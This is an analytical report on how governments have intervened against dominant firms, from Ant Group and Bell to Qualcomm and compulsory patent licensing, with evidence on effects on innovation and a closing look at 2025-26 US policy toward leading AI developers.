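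In April 2021 regulators gave Ant more detailed orders. It had to become a financial holding company, which meant the central bank would supervise it and it would have to hold more capital. Ant also had to separate its loans from its payment app, shrink its giant money-market fund and stop using its data to gain an unfair advantage. It moved its lending into a new consumer finance company with outside shareholders. An investor owned by the city of Hangzhou later bought 10% of that company.

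Regulators opened a separate antitrust case against Alibaba on 24 December 2020. On 10 April 2021 they fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, and ordered it to stop forcing merchants to choose between Alibaba and its competitors. The case took less than four months, while the American government's unsuccessful suit against Meta took almost five years. Alibaba accepted the penalty and publicly thanked the regulators.

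Other changes are harder to attribute to the government. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. Ant presented this as its own decision. Stock exchanges make a company wait after a change of control before it can list, so the decision delayed any new share sale. That makes it less likely that Ma acted purely for commercial reasons, though no public order required him to step back.

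Alibaba's plan to split into six business groups, announced in March 2023, looks more like the company's own choice than a government break-up. The antitrust ruling had not required it, and managers said that smaller units could respond faster and raise their own money. In November, Alibaba cancelled an important part of the plan, the separation of its cloud computing business, without any visible objection from Beijing. The company blamed American restrictions on advanced chips.

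The state also acquired small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In January 2023 a fund connected to China's internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou and gained the right to appoint a director. A 1% shareholder would normally have very little influence, but the board seat gave officials a say in a business that distributed news and video. The fund's stake did not include shares in the parent company or Ant. The American government's stake in Intel, from 2025, is about 10% but came without a board seat.

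Beijing reduced the power of Ant's founder, Jack Ma, without having to replace the workforce, because most of the people who ran the technology stayed. Ant's chief executive, Simon Hu, resigned in March 2021, but its chairman, Eric Jing, took over his job, and the company kept running Alipay with its own engineers. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months after the share sale collapsed and later spent long periods abroad.

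Ant's owners kept their shares, but the shares lost much of their value. Investors who had applied to buy shares got their money back. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan and said technology companies had fixed most of the problems in their financial businesses. Ant then offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its valuation in the 2020 share sale. Part of the fall reflected a general slump in Chinese technology shares, but the lending rules had also permanently reduced what Ant could earn.

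The government paid no compensation for any of this, because it had acted as a regulator and had not formally taken the company. The campaign also reduced private investment in Chinese technology companies, and by 2023 officials were publicly trying to reassure entrepreneurs that the state still wanted them to succeed.

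## Patterns across many cases

The Defense Department helped AT&T keep Western Electric in 1956, but it could not stop the company's break-up a generation later. Either case alone would give a misleading idea of how much the military's wishes count. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, collected American antitrust cases in which national security had played a part to look for a pattern.

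### Eleven antitrust cases

O'Keefe searched legal and historical writing, and some court decisions, for cases where others had discussed in some depth how security, including foreign policy, influenced enforcement. For each case he recorded whether the government sued or held back, whether the president was involved, and whether security and economic aims pointed to different outcomes and, if so, which aim prevailed.

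He then asked whether the security concern was about the same conduct as the antitrust complaint. To illustrate an unrelated concern, he described a company that sells guns and butter and wants to merge with another butter seller. If the government uses the butter merger as leverage to get lower gun prices, it is using antitrust law for an unrelated purpose. Companies have particular reason to fear this because they could be sued over conduct that officials would otherwise have tolerated.

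O'Keefe's text announces twelve cases, but his table holds eleven.

| Case, with O'Keefe's date | What happened | Did the aims conflict? | Which prevailed | President involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German sabotage, 1916 | Prosecutors convicted agents who disrupted arms exports | No | – | No |
| Military optics, 1940 | Bausch & Lomb settled over its cartel with Zeiss of Germany | No | – | No |
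| Synthetic rubber, 1942 | Standard Oil accepted the wartime licensing decree | No | – | Yes |
| Union Pacific, 1943 | The government stopped a price-fixing prosecution | Yes | Security | Yes |
| Oil cartel, 1952 | The government sued, then weakened its case | Yes | Security (generally) | Yes |
| Bananas in Guatemala, 1953 | The government delayed a suit, brought it, then settled | Yes | Security (generally) | Yes |
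| Uranium cartel, 1972 | One American firm paid a small fine | Yes | Security (speculative) | No |
| AT&T, 1974 | The government broke up the company | Yes | Economics | Yes |
| Transatlantic air fares, 1984 | President Reagan halted an investigation | Yes | Security | Yes |
| Defence mergers, 1985–99 | Regulators let most of them through | Generally not | – | No |
| Pentagon merger review, 2015 | The Pentagon gave up a bid for its own power to block mergers | Yes | Economics | No |

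Security and economic aims conflicted in seven cases. Security prevailed in five and economics in two. O'Keefe found that the president was involved in five of the seven, but this may be an undercount because he assumed a president had stayed out whenever he found no evidence of involvement.

When national security concerns prevailed, the government usually treated the firm more leniently. In 1943 Thurman Arnold, who had won the rubber decree the year before, tried to prosecute the railroads for price-fixing. He also wanted to indict Union Pacific's chairman, Averell Harriman, who became ambassador to the Soviet Union that year. Officials quashed the case in the name of national defence, and Arnold resigned.

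The oil case shows more clearly that firms can gain protection when the government needs their help abroad. In June 1952 President Truman ordered a criminal investigation of seven international oil companies that had fixed prices and divided up markets, although his security advisers had warned that a prosecution would help Soviet propaganda. But Iran had nationalised its British-owned oil industry, and the State Department wanted the big companies to form a consortium to resolve the crisis. Truman agreed and reduced the case from criminal to civil.

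The government was suing the oil companies, but it also needed their help because it had no oil industry of its own. The companies already had enough oil elsewhere. They told the Eisenhower administration they would join the consortium only in the interest of national security, and insisted on antitrust immunity for producing Iranian oil. The Justice Department granted it and dropped its allegations about production and refining. It later settled with three of the companies and in 1968 dropped the suit against two others.

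O'Keefe found only one case in which the government turned antitrust law against a firm for unrelated security reasons. The Justice Department had found grounds to sue United Fruit, which dominated the American banana market, when Guatemala's left-wing government began seizing the company's land. President Eisenhower and his diplomats postponed the suit. After an American-backed coup in 1954, they let it go ahead to show that they did not work for United Fruit. Even this is a weak example, because the investigation had begun for ordinary economic reasons. It is better evidence that officials will delay or revive an existing case than that they will invent one.

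Few of these firms had a decisive technology lead. The cases about bananas, railways and air fares have little in common with AI, and AT&T is the closest match in the table. The study is therefore more useful for understanding how departments fight over an important company than for estimating how a technology lead affects the outcome.

### Did economics gain weight?

O'Keefe concludes that economic considerations have gained weight over time. Security prevailed in all four conflicts that he dates between 1940 and 1972, while economics prevailed in two of the three since then. He plausibly attributes the change to the Chicago school, a group of economists and lawyers who in the late 1970s persuaded many judges and officials that antitrust should mainly serve consumers and efficient markets. The end of the Cold War may also have made security less pressing, in which case the trend could reverse.

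But there are only three late cases. If the two economic victories were distributed at random among the seven conflicts, both would be among the last three about one time in seven.

The uranium case makes the trend look even weaker. O'Keefe generally dates a case from the start of significant enforcement, but he dates this one from 1972, when foreign producers formed the cartel. He says the Justice Department learned of it only in 1978. If the case is dated from 1978, the late conflicts split two to two. The coding of the case is also a guess. The American member of the cartel, Gulf Oil, paid only $40,000, and two writers suspected that pressure from Canada and the State Department explained the leniency.

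In the 2015 episode, after Lockheed Martin bought the helicopter maker Sikorsky, the Pentagon wanted independent authority to review defence mergers because it thought the antitrust agencies were too lenient. The agencies objected and the Pentagon backed down, and no firm was sued. O'Keefe counts this as a win for economics, like the AT&T break-up, but here the economic side wanted to keep the more lenient policy. Excluding this episode and including the 1978 uranium case gives security a two-to-one lead in the late period.

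There is better support for the narrower claim that courts have been reluctant to let security arguments save a merger, as McLaughlin (2024) found in *National Security and Competition*. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court told courts to focus on how a business practice affects competition. In 1989, a judge blocked a merger involving Imo Industries despite finding that it could be in the interest of a strong national defence. McLaughlin expects real conflicts between security and competition to be rare, because a merger that leaves the military with fewer suppliers can raise the prices it pays and lower the quality of what it buys.

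However, judges rule only on cases that reach them, and the White House can stop a case before trial. Roosevelt's administration did this with the railway prosecution, and Reagan did it with the air-fare investigation. A firm that expects its security argument to fail in court can still ask the White House to intervene.

### Qualcomm

The case that most resembles a dispute over an AI developer, FTC v. Qualcomm, was still undecided when O'Keefe wrote. Qualcomm was the dominant supplier of certain modem chips, which connect phones to cellular networks. It also held standard-essential patents, which cover technology that phones must use to follow the common cellular standard. Owners of such patents usually promise to license them on fair terms. The FTC sued in 2017, alleging that Qualcomm used its position in chips to get better terms for its patents and harm competing chipmakers.

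Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC in 2019 and ordered Qualcomm to change its licensing practices worldwide. The Justice Department sided with Qualcomm on appeal, arguing that the order would reduce the company's research spending and weaken the United States in 5G, the new generation of mobile networks. Ellen Lord, a senior Pentagon official, said harming Qualcomm could undermine efforts to reduce China's dominance in 5G. The Energy Department also warned of a threat to national security.

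The FTC replied that antitrust law did not allow for these arguments, and that an industry free of anticompetitive restraints would be more innovative anyway. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, citing the Defense and Energy Departments' warnings as one reason.

Qualcomm won its appeal in August 2020. Haug Partners' *Ninth Circuit Reverses Northern District of California Decision in FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020) notes that the decision was unanimous. The judges threw out both Koh's ruling and her order on competition grounds. According to Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Inc* (2020), they distinguished illegal anticompetitive behaviour from legal "hypercompetitive" behaviour. The FTC decided in 2021 not to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

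The security arguments clearly helped Qualcomm in the short run, since it did not have to rewrite its licences while it appealed. Their effect on the final ruling is much harder to judge, because the court found no violation and so did not have to choose between security and competition. Ballard Spahr's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Trial Court Finding That Qualcomm Violated Antitrust Laws* (2020) points out that the two enforcers had also disagreed about the antitrust law itself. Qualcomm might therefore have won without the Pentagon's help.

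### Seizures of foreign-owned firms

Government seizures of foreign companies give researchers many more cases to study. *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs* (Kobrin, 1980), a study of less developed countries, treats seizure as one of several policies a government can use to make a foreign company's local subsidiary serve national aims. Kobrin counts seizures in "acts", each covering all the firms a country takes in one industry in one year, so taking a single mine counts the same as taking twenty.

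By this measure, governments in 79 developing countries carried out 598 acts of seizure between 1960 and 1985. More than 300 governments held power in those countries over the period, and 28 of them carried out 374 of the acts, so most governments seized little or nothing. Seizures became less common after the 1970s but picked up again from the mid-1990s. Mining and oil companies were the most exposed, and the timing of seizures followed swings in mineral prices.

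Researchers have found it harder to establish why some governments seize companies and others don't. David Jodice compared 50 developing countries and reported in 1980 that internal war was among the main causes of seizures between 1968 and 1976. Michael Minor tried to reproduce this result in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity* and could not. In his best attempt, changes in political violence explained only 6.5% of the variation in seizures, and in most attempts they explained 2% or less. He suspected a clerical error, or differences between the preliminary data Jodice had used and the published version.

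Jodice's other main finding, that unstable export earnings were the strongest influence on seizures, has held up better. Minor and Kobrin reached similar conclusions about economic trouble. A government short of money may take over a profitable mine even if the company has done nothing to provoke it, so the size of a firm's lead may not explain every intervention.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon explained in the 1970s why mines and oilfields were so vulnerable. Before a foreign company builds a copper mine, the government needs its money and expertise, so it has to offer good terms. The company then spends a fortune on shafts, railways and smelters that it can't take home. Local employees learn how to run the mine, and the government can hire outside engineers for the rest. The company has lost most of its bargaining power, so the government can raise taxes, demand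 a share of the business or take all of it. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

In August 1969 President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia invited the foreign copper companies to sell 51% of their shares to the government. According to Minor, company officials had met the previous December to discuss a paper on a hypothetical takeover. They asked technical questions but did not object to the idea.

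The bargain changes if the company keeps bringing in technology that the government can't get elsewhere. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He measured the outcome of each bargain mainly by how much of the subsidiary the parent company owned. In industries where technology kept changing and production was spread across many countries, the parent's bargaining power eroded very slowly and might even grow. Governments were more likely to gain power where the technology was mature. Even oil companies recovered some bargaining power when production moved into deep and difficult waters.

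The ownership share is an imperfect measure because some companies want a local partner. In a survey by Paul Beamish that Kobrin cites, 57% of respondents in developing countries gave government pressure as a reason for a joint venture, but 38% said they needed the partner's skills. A third of the subsidiaries were in Brazil and Mexico, though Kobrin found much the same results when he allowed for this. He compared industries and countries rather than following each company for decades, so his evidence about how bargaining power changes over time is indirect.

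These were also foreign companies in poorer countries. A government dealing with a leading firm at home has more local engineers to call on, and it can regulate the firm's headquarters as well as a branch. The basic calculation should still be similar, because a state that takes over a firm in a fast-moving industry gets its current product but also needs people who can develop the next one.

At present, an AI developer has some protection even from a government that seized its model weights, because the government would still need the company's people to continue the research. Automated AI research could remove much of this protection, since a government with the weights and enough compute would need far fewer of those people. The developer's position would then be more like that of the copper companies, even though its technology was still changing quickly.

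### Leaders that governments left whole

Studies of intervention usually start with cases in which a government acted. O'Keefe could find only documented cases, and people rarely write about lawsuits that nobody considered bringing. Suppose governments had faced fifty firms with a decisive lead and acted against ten. A historian who studied only those ten could learn a lot about how governments intervene, but could not tell that they usually did not intervene.

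Defence mergers show how large the distortion can be. McLaughlin reports that American regulators approved more than 300 of them between 1979 and 1994 and litigated four. Judges blocked at least three of the four. About 99% of the mergers went through, but someone who read only the court decisions would conclude that defence mergers nearly always fail. These figures also leave out deals that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal.

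Kobrin's study of manufacturers has less of this problem because he started with companies and then looked at how they had fared. But he removed eleven firms that said they no longer manufactured in developing countries. If governments had driven some of them out, his sample would make the remaining companies look stronger than they were.

No government has split up ASML, TSMC or Nvidia, or forced any of them to license its main technology to rivals. ASML still has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, though its lead is less complete because Google and AMD make competing ones.

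Governments have restricted whom ASML, TSMC and Nvidia can sell to. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld permission to ship ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. In 2020, American rules cut TSMC off from Huawei, then one of its largest customers. The United States has limited sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the limits several times.

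Governments have also helped ASML and TSMC. In 2024 the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven to keep ASML from expanding elsewhere. The United States agreed to subsidise TSMC's factories in Arizona, and Taiwan's government owns about 6% of the company.

A government that wants to keep a technology from a rival country has a reason to leave a sole supplier intact. An export ban is much easier to enforce against one company, such as ASML in Veldhoven, than against five companies in five countries, each of which would gain by breaking the ban. Competition for ASML might have given the United States cheaper machines, but it would also have made them harder to keep out of China.

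The authorities did stop Nvidia from expanding through an acquisition. In 2020 it agreed to buy Arm, a British company whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. According to the OECD's *National security considerations in competition enforcement*, British competition officials worried that Nvidia could restrict its rivals' access to those designs. The British government opened a separate national security review, and the FTC also challenged the deal. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in 2022. It was not broken up, but it did not gain control of designs it could have used to shut out competitors.

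Security restrictions can also strengthen the companies that remain. Britain banned new Huawei equipment in its 5G networks from 2021 and ordered operators to remove the old equipment by 2027. The OECD explains that such a ban can take a technically capable competitor out of the market. A government could therefore widen a favoured firm's lead without meaning to.

Three famous companies show that a decisive lead, even in a technology that governments consider vital, does not by itself lead to a break-up or seizure. They can't show how often governments leave a leading company intact. The results also depend heavily on what a researcher counts. ASML would count as a case of government control, because the Dutch state has for years decided who may buy its best machines, but not as a case of break-up.

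### What holds up

The most reliable pattern is that governments treat a firm more carefully when they need its future work. The oil companies got immunity because Washington needed them in Iran. The Pentagon defended Qualcomm because it wanted the company to keep developing 5G. Kobrin's manufacturers also kept their bargaining power when the host country needed technology that was still changing. Selection alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, since Kobrin did not use government action against companies as a basis for choosing them.

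AT&T is the main exception, but the government could break up the company without losing the telephone network. The same engineers kept the network running under new owners. The Pentagon's dependence on AT&T was a stronger argument against shutting down the network than against dividing it.

Fairly good evidence also suggests that antitrust officials do not have the final say over a firm that matters to national security. Presidents or other departments intervened in cases about products as different as oil, bananas and airline tickets. O'Keefe's figure of five presidents in seven conflicts is less reliable, because historians are more likely to study a case if a president was involved.

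Security-driven antitrust suits are rare, but that is less reassuring for companies than it sounds, because officials can make threats in private and leave no record. They can also punish a firm under other laws, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use the company's models.

None of these studies gives the probability that a government will act against a firm with a decisive lead. To estimate it, a researcher would have to list such firms without first looking at what governments did to them, then record what happened to each. The list would be contentious because people disagree about which leads were decisive.

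## Statistical studies of what licensing and break-ups did to innovation

American electronics boomed after Bell had to license its patents in 1956, and many new kinds of telephone equipment came onto the market after the government split the company in 1984. Either might have happened anyway, so a few economists have tried to measure how much the government's orders contributed, mostly by counting patents. Monika Schnitzer and Martin Watzinger worked on all the Bell studies below, so these studies support one another less than studies by separate teams would.

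### How the comparison works

Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to study orders that affect some patents or technical fields but not similar ones. They subtract the change in invention in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. This removes the effect of anything that raised invention equally in both groups, such as a strong economy.

Watzinger and colleagues applied the method to the 1956 decree. They matched 4,533 patents that Bell had obtained before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technical class and number of earlier citations. New patents have to cite the older ones they build on, so the economists counted how often other companies' new patents cited each group.

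| Citations per patent per year | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Similar patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Citations to both groups fell, because inventors lose interest in old patents, but citations to Bell's patents fell less. If they had fallen by 0.064 like the others, they would have ended at 0.115 citations per patent per year. They ended at 0.135, which is 17% higher but only about one extra citation a year for every fifty patents.

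The subtraction measures the order's effect only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without it. Nobody can observe that, but economists can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the order, as they did here from 1949 to 1954.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention. A patent shows that somebody disclosed something new, whether or not anyone sold it. A firm with new competitors may patent more of its inventions without inventing more. Firms also keep some inventions secret. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that Clarence Hickman of Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers hid it because they thought customers who feared being recorded would use the telephone less. Citation counts have other flaws, because patent examiners add some citations, and a company that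 uses a licence to make a product without inventing anything further leaves none.

### The Bell decree of 1956

The 17% figure comes from a 2017 working paper. In the 2020 journal version, Watzinger and colleagues again report a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. The size of the effect also seems to have held up. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) repeated the published comparison without Bell's transistor patents and found extra citations equal to about 17% of those the comparison patents received.

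The dating changed slightly between the two versions. In the working paper, citations rise from 1955, after Bell and the government had begun discussing a settlement. In *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, the two groups diverge in 1956. Both versions value the extra inventions at up to almost $6 billion. This is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made any of them without Bell's patents.

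Start-ups and individual inventors gained the most. The working paper finds that they cited Bell's patents 32% more than they otherwise would have. Citations from larger and older companies rose by about 6%, too little to distinguish from no change. Before the decree, Bell preferred to trade licences for access to the licensee's patents. New companies had few patents to offer, and the decree removed their need to bargain.

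Watzinger and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that Bell's technology had become more interesting in the mid-1950s. If so, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had licensing arrangements with Bell, should have cited it more as well, but their citations of Bell's patents did not rise. The second was that researchers leaving Bell had carried its ideas with them. But former Bell inventors and their collaborators cited its patents less than expected after the decree, and the whole gain came from people with no connection to the company.

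The free patents led to almost no extra citations in telephone equipment, the field the government had sued over. Bell still controlled nearly all the customers there, so rivals had little reason to spend money on improving telephones, even though the free licences saved them a royalty of a few per cent of sales. A witness told Congress that permission to use a patent was "rather a useless thing" without a market for the product. Bell had no such hold over buyers in fields such as measuring instruments and motor vehicles.

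Bell's own patenting in telephone technology showed no sign of slowing, which suggests that another explanation, that the field was running out of new ideas, is wrong. The result was less stark when Watzinger and colleagues used a broader measure, counting all new patents in narrow technical fields that contained at least one of Bell's free patents. Between 1955 and 1960, these fields produced about 25% more patents than expected from the comparison, and fields related to telephone equipment had a smaller gain. That increase began in 1953, however, so the decree cannot have caused all of it.

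### The transistor

Bell started licensing the transistor in 1952, while the government was suing it but before any court ordered it to. Nagler and colleagues matched 72 transistor patents with similar patents and found that licensing raised other companies' citations of the transistor patents by about 135%. Many of the extra citations came from other technical fields. After 1956, by contrast, most of the gain from Bell's ordinary patents was in each patent's own field.

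Citations to the transistor patents did not rise further when the decree cut the royalty to zero. Bell had already lowered the royalty to 2% in 1953, and any company could get a licence on standard terms. Access to the patents seems to have mattered much more than removing the remaining 2% royalty.

Nagler and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the licences from that of Bell's training sessions. Companies that attended the sessions increased their follow-on invention the most relative to their earlier patenting, but companies that did not attend produced most of the additional patents. Both the licences and the training seem to have mattered. Their effects are hard to separate because training came with each licence, and Bell also published the material in books that engineers called "Ma Bell's cookbook".

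The 135% estimate is uncertain because no other patent of the period is a good match for the transistor. Even RCA's television patent, the most cited in the comparison group, had far narrower uses. The 2017 working paper used a wider set of transistor-related patents and put the increase at 52%. To avoid relying on matched patents, Nagler and colleagues compared citations to the same transistor patents from different industries, and again found a gain only outside telecommunications. They also concede that licensing may have sped up inventions that somebody would have made later. Jack Kilby, who co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors on Bell's course, but others would probably have thought of the circuit eventually.

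### German chemical patents after the First World War

The United States confiscated all enemy-owned patents a week before the Armistice of November 1918. They included more than 4,500 chemical patents, most of them German. Between 1919 and 1926 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of these to 326 American firms. Moser and Voena's *Compulsory Licensing* (2012) compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry that received at least one licence with nearly 7,000 that received none. American inventors obtained 20% to 25% more patents in the licensed fields.

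The gains took much longer to appear than in the Bell case. The full effect came eight to nine years after licensing, and the strongest results are for patents granted after 1931. The Patent Office usually took two or three years to grant a patent, so inventors did the work somewhat earlier. But even their applications peaked six to nine years after most of the licences. By the 1930s the licensed fields were producing nearly 60% more patents than they would have without licensing.

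American firms lacked the skill to use the German patents they had obtained. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from the confiscated patents and failed. The German company BASF had omitted critical information from the patent application for its ammonia process, and American firms needed almost a decade to reproduce the process. American firms seem to have learned largely by making the products. At DuPont, patents licensed to the company itself had about four times as much effect as those licensed to other firms.

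American companies chose which patents to license, which could bias the comparison if they picked fields that were about to grow or fields in which they were especially weak. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the comparison using every enemy patent that firms could have licensed. One version gave a slightly smaller effect and another a somewhat larger one, so the companies' choices probably did not cause the result. French inventors, who could not get these licences, showed no gain in the same fields.

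Companies took about a year to build on the transistor after licensing it, and most of a decade to build on licensed German chemistry. The American electronics companies already had capable engineers, and Bell taught them about the transistor.

### The break-ups of Bell and Standard Oil

The 1984 break-up of Bell opened the telephone equipment market to competitors, which free licences had not done. Western Electric's share of Bell's equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

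Watzinger and Schnitzer studied the effect of the Bell break-up on invention by comparing 232 technical fields where Bell had obtained at least five patents in the decade before the 1974 suit with 6,144 related fields where it had been less active. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends until the settlement in 1982. From then to 1990, American inventors filed 19.0% more patents a year in Bell's fields than would be expected from the comparison fields. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.0% to 31.1%, so an increase is likely but its size is quite uncertain. The central estimate amounts to 1,065 additional patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors.

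Established companies did more of the inventing this time. About half of the increase came from firms that already had patents in the same area of technology, and just over a third from firms that had never patented before. Many capable companies had apparently been waiting for access to Bell's customers. Invention also became more diverse, as the number of narrow specialities with at least one new patent rose by 7% and the share of citations going to Bell's patents fell by about 36%.

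Watzinger and Schnitzer ran a similar comparison for Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport to shut out other refiners. They estimate that patenting in oil-related fields rose by 14.9% after the 1911 break-up, with an interval from 5.3% to 24.6%. Patent records from before 1910 often leave out the owner, so they counted a field as oil-related if a patent filed there between 1931 and 1940 had "oil" in its title or its owner's name. The evidence is weaker as a result, because fields that had grown for other reasons were more likely to contain such a patent. Car ownership was also rising quickly, which would have encouraged research into petrol even without a break-up.

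Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that it would be quite a coincidence if unrelated events had raised invention just after two break-ups more than 70 years apart, but they admit that there have been too few break-ups to test this.

Both splits separated a bottleneck from businesses that depended on it. Felix Poege has studied another kind of split, the 1952 break-up of I.G. Farben, in which the Allies divided one chemical company into several that could compete with each other. The Bell estimate is a poor guide to that kind, which divides the research itself, because AT&T kept Western Electric and most of Bell Labs.

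### Did other changes cause the gains after 1984?

The American government changed several other rules at about the same time. The FCC began regulating data services differently in 1980, inventors could patent software from 1981, and an appeals court set up in 1982 may have made patents more attractive. Also, about a quarter of Bell's patents were in basic electrical components, including semiconductors, which were improving quickly anyway.

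When Watzinger and Schnitzer excluded software and data patents, their estimate fell only from 19.0% to 16.1%. They got a similar result when they redefined the affected fields using the patents of foreign telephone manufacturers such as Ericsson and Nokia. The gain was largest in the fields closest to telecommunications, as one would expect if the break-up caused it. Research spending among telecommunications companies unconnected to Bell also rose, from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, which suggests that they were doing more research and not just filing more patents.

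These replies deal fairly well with the changes in patent law. The effect of the split is harder to separate from that of the settlement's other terms, such as equal connections for every long-distance carrier. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that the FCC had spent decades trying to open the market with rules while Bell was still one company. The new rules may have worked better because the local companies no longer had a reason to evade them. If so, the 19% measures the effect of the split and the rules together, and a government that copied only one of them might see a smaller effect.

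### Bell Labs after the break-up

On the day the break-up took effect, the New York Times warned that Bell Labs might lose funding and turn towards short-term product development. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that Bell's successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than an artificial comparison company, a fall of 24%. They built the comparison from the patent records of IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%), a mixture that had tracked Bell's record before 1982.

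The successors filed about 16 more of the most important patents a year than expected, counting those that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations. Bell had averaged about 43 such patents a year in the 1970s and early 1980s. One explanation is that a monopolist gains little from inventing a replacement for its own product, as with Hickman's answering machine, but AT&T now faced competitors who would invent one anyway.

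Other evidence from the 1980s is reassuring. AT&T raised its research budget from about $2 billion at the break-up to $2.7 billion in 1988 and still spent about a tenth of the laboratory's money on basic research. Work done there between 1982 and 1990 led to four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards.

However, a comparison for a single company is easily distorted. IBM makes up almost half of the artificial Bell used for comparison, and the government dropped its own case against IBM on the day of the Bell settlement. If IBM then patented more freely, the comparison would overstate Bell's fall. The data also end in 1990, too early to settle the argument about the laboratory's decline. AT&T moved most of Bell Labs into a new company, Lucent, in 1996. Lucent shrank sharply after the telecommunications crash of 2001, and in 2008 its successor largely stopped doing basic physics research.

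People who blame the break-up argue that competition took away the monopoly profits that had paid for patient research. The study shows that the break-up did not quickly ruin the laboratory, but a slow decline could still have started in 1984. Counts of highly cited patents do little to show whether it did, because Bell had dozens of those every year and inventions as important as the transistor were much rarer.

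### Does the threat of licensing discourage research?

A firm that expects to have to share its next invention has less reason to pay for it. After the 1956 decree, Bell built somewhat less on its own earlier patents, but this decrease was smaller than the increase in how much other companies built on them. AT&T's research spending stayed at about 0.5% of its revenue from 1949 to 1960, and Bell Labs' staff grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. The laboratory shifted towards telecommunications, the only business the decree left open to Bell.

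But Bell was an unusual company. Regulators let it earn a set return on its investments, so it had little reason to cut research, and it could still charge royalties on later patents. Watzinger and colleagues write that it would be surprising if other firms responded as mildly to forced licensing. Licensing also brought competitors into industries where Bell sold nothing, so Bell lost no sales there. A firm that had to license its main product would lose much more.

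Bell seems to have reacted before the decree took effect. Only patents issued before 24 January 1956 became free, and from early 1955 Bell's recent applications took longer to be granted than other companies' did, which suggests that Bell was delaying them until after the deadline. A firm that expects such an order may withhold its work even if it doesn't do less of it.

The German chemical industry offers another test, because its patents were the ones licensed to American firms. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, found that licensing in the United States was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. According to a Hoover Institution summary, German firms whose patents were licensed began to patent more in the affected fields. More firms also started doing research in those fields, so competition may have pushed the original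 owners to keep inventing.

But the Germans lost their patents once, after a world war, and could reasonably hope not to lose them again. Bell lost royalties only on patents it already held. Neither case shows what a firm would do if it expected the government to take each new invention as soon as it appeared. The evidence that licensing does little harm to research therefore applies best to a single order covering existing technology.

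### Reading the results when the aim is security

All these studies count more invention by more companies as a success, and it often is one for a government that fears dependence on a single supplier. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987, which gave buyers many more alternatives to Western Electric.

A government that fears the technology itself should see the same results as a drawback. When start-ups build 32% more on a leader's patents, more people, some of them abroad, can use and improve the technology, and officials have more people to watch. Foreign inventors also took out more American patents in Bell's fields after 1984, although they may have developed some of that technology earlier for their home markets. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that the United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications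 equipment in 1978 but a $2.6 billion deficit by 1988. That may not matter much if the new suppliers are allies, but it would matter a great deal if they were in a hostile country.

Patent data are also of very little use for assessing the harms that security officials worry about. They do not record accidents or misuse, and a 19% rise in patenting cannot show whether the Pentagon was right that a divided telephone network would be harder to restore after an attack. The most sensitive inventions may be missing from the data. Nagler and colleagues had to remove 27 patents from their transistor study because secrecy orders in the Second World War had delayed their publication.

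American chemists had legal access to German patents for years before they could do much with them, so a lack of know-how can slow the spread of a technology even after a government has licensed it. A government that wanted capable domestic rivals quickly would also have to arrange for teaching, as Bell did with the transistor. A government that wanted to limit who could use the technology would have more reason to worry about training than about royalties.

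## What governments did with leading AI developers in 2025 and 2026

The government imposed remedies on Bell that economists could later study. No government has publicly ordered an AI developer to license its models to competitors or to split up. In 2025 and 2026 governments dealt with the leading developers in other ways, including procurement bans, export controls and private requests. Most of the action came from the American executive branch, which began by helping the companies.

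### Support from Washington, rules from the states

A 2023 order by President Joe Biden had required companies training the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The next day he stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. He offered to use emergency declarations to help them get electricity.

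The states were less accommodating. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Whether a company falls under the strictest duties depends on its revenue and how much computation it uses in training, not on whether it is ahead of its rivals. New York adopted a similar law in December. That month Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy.

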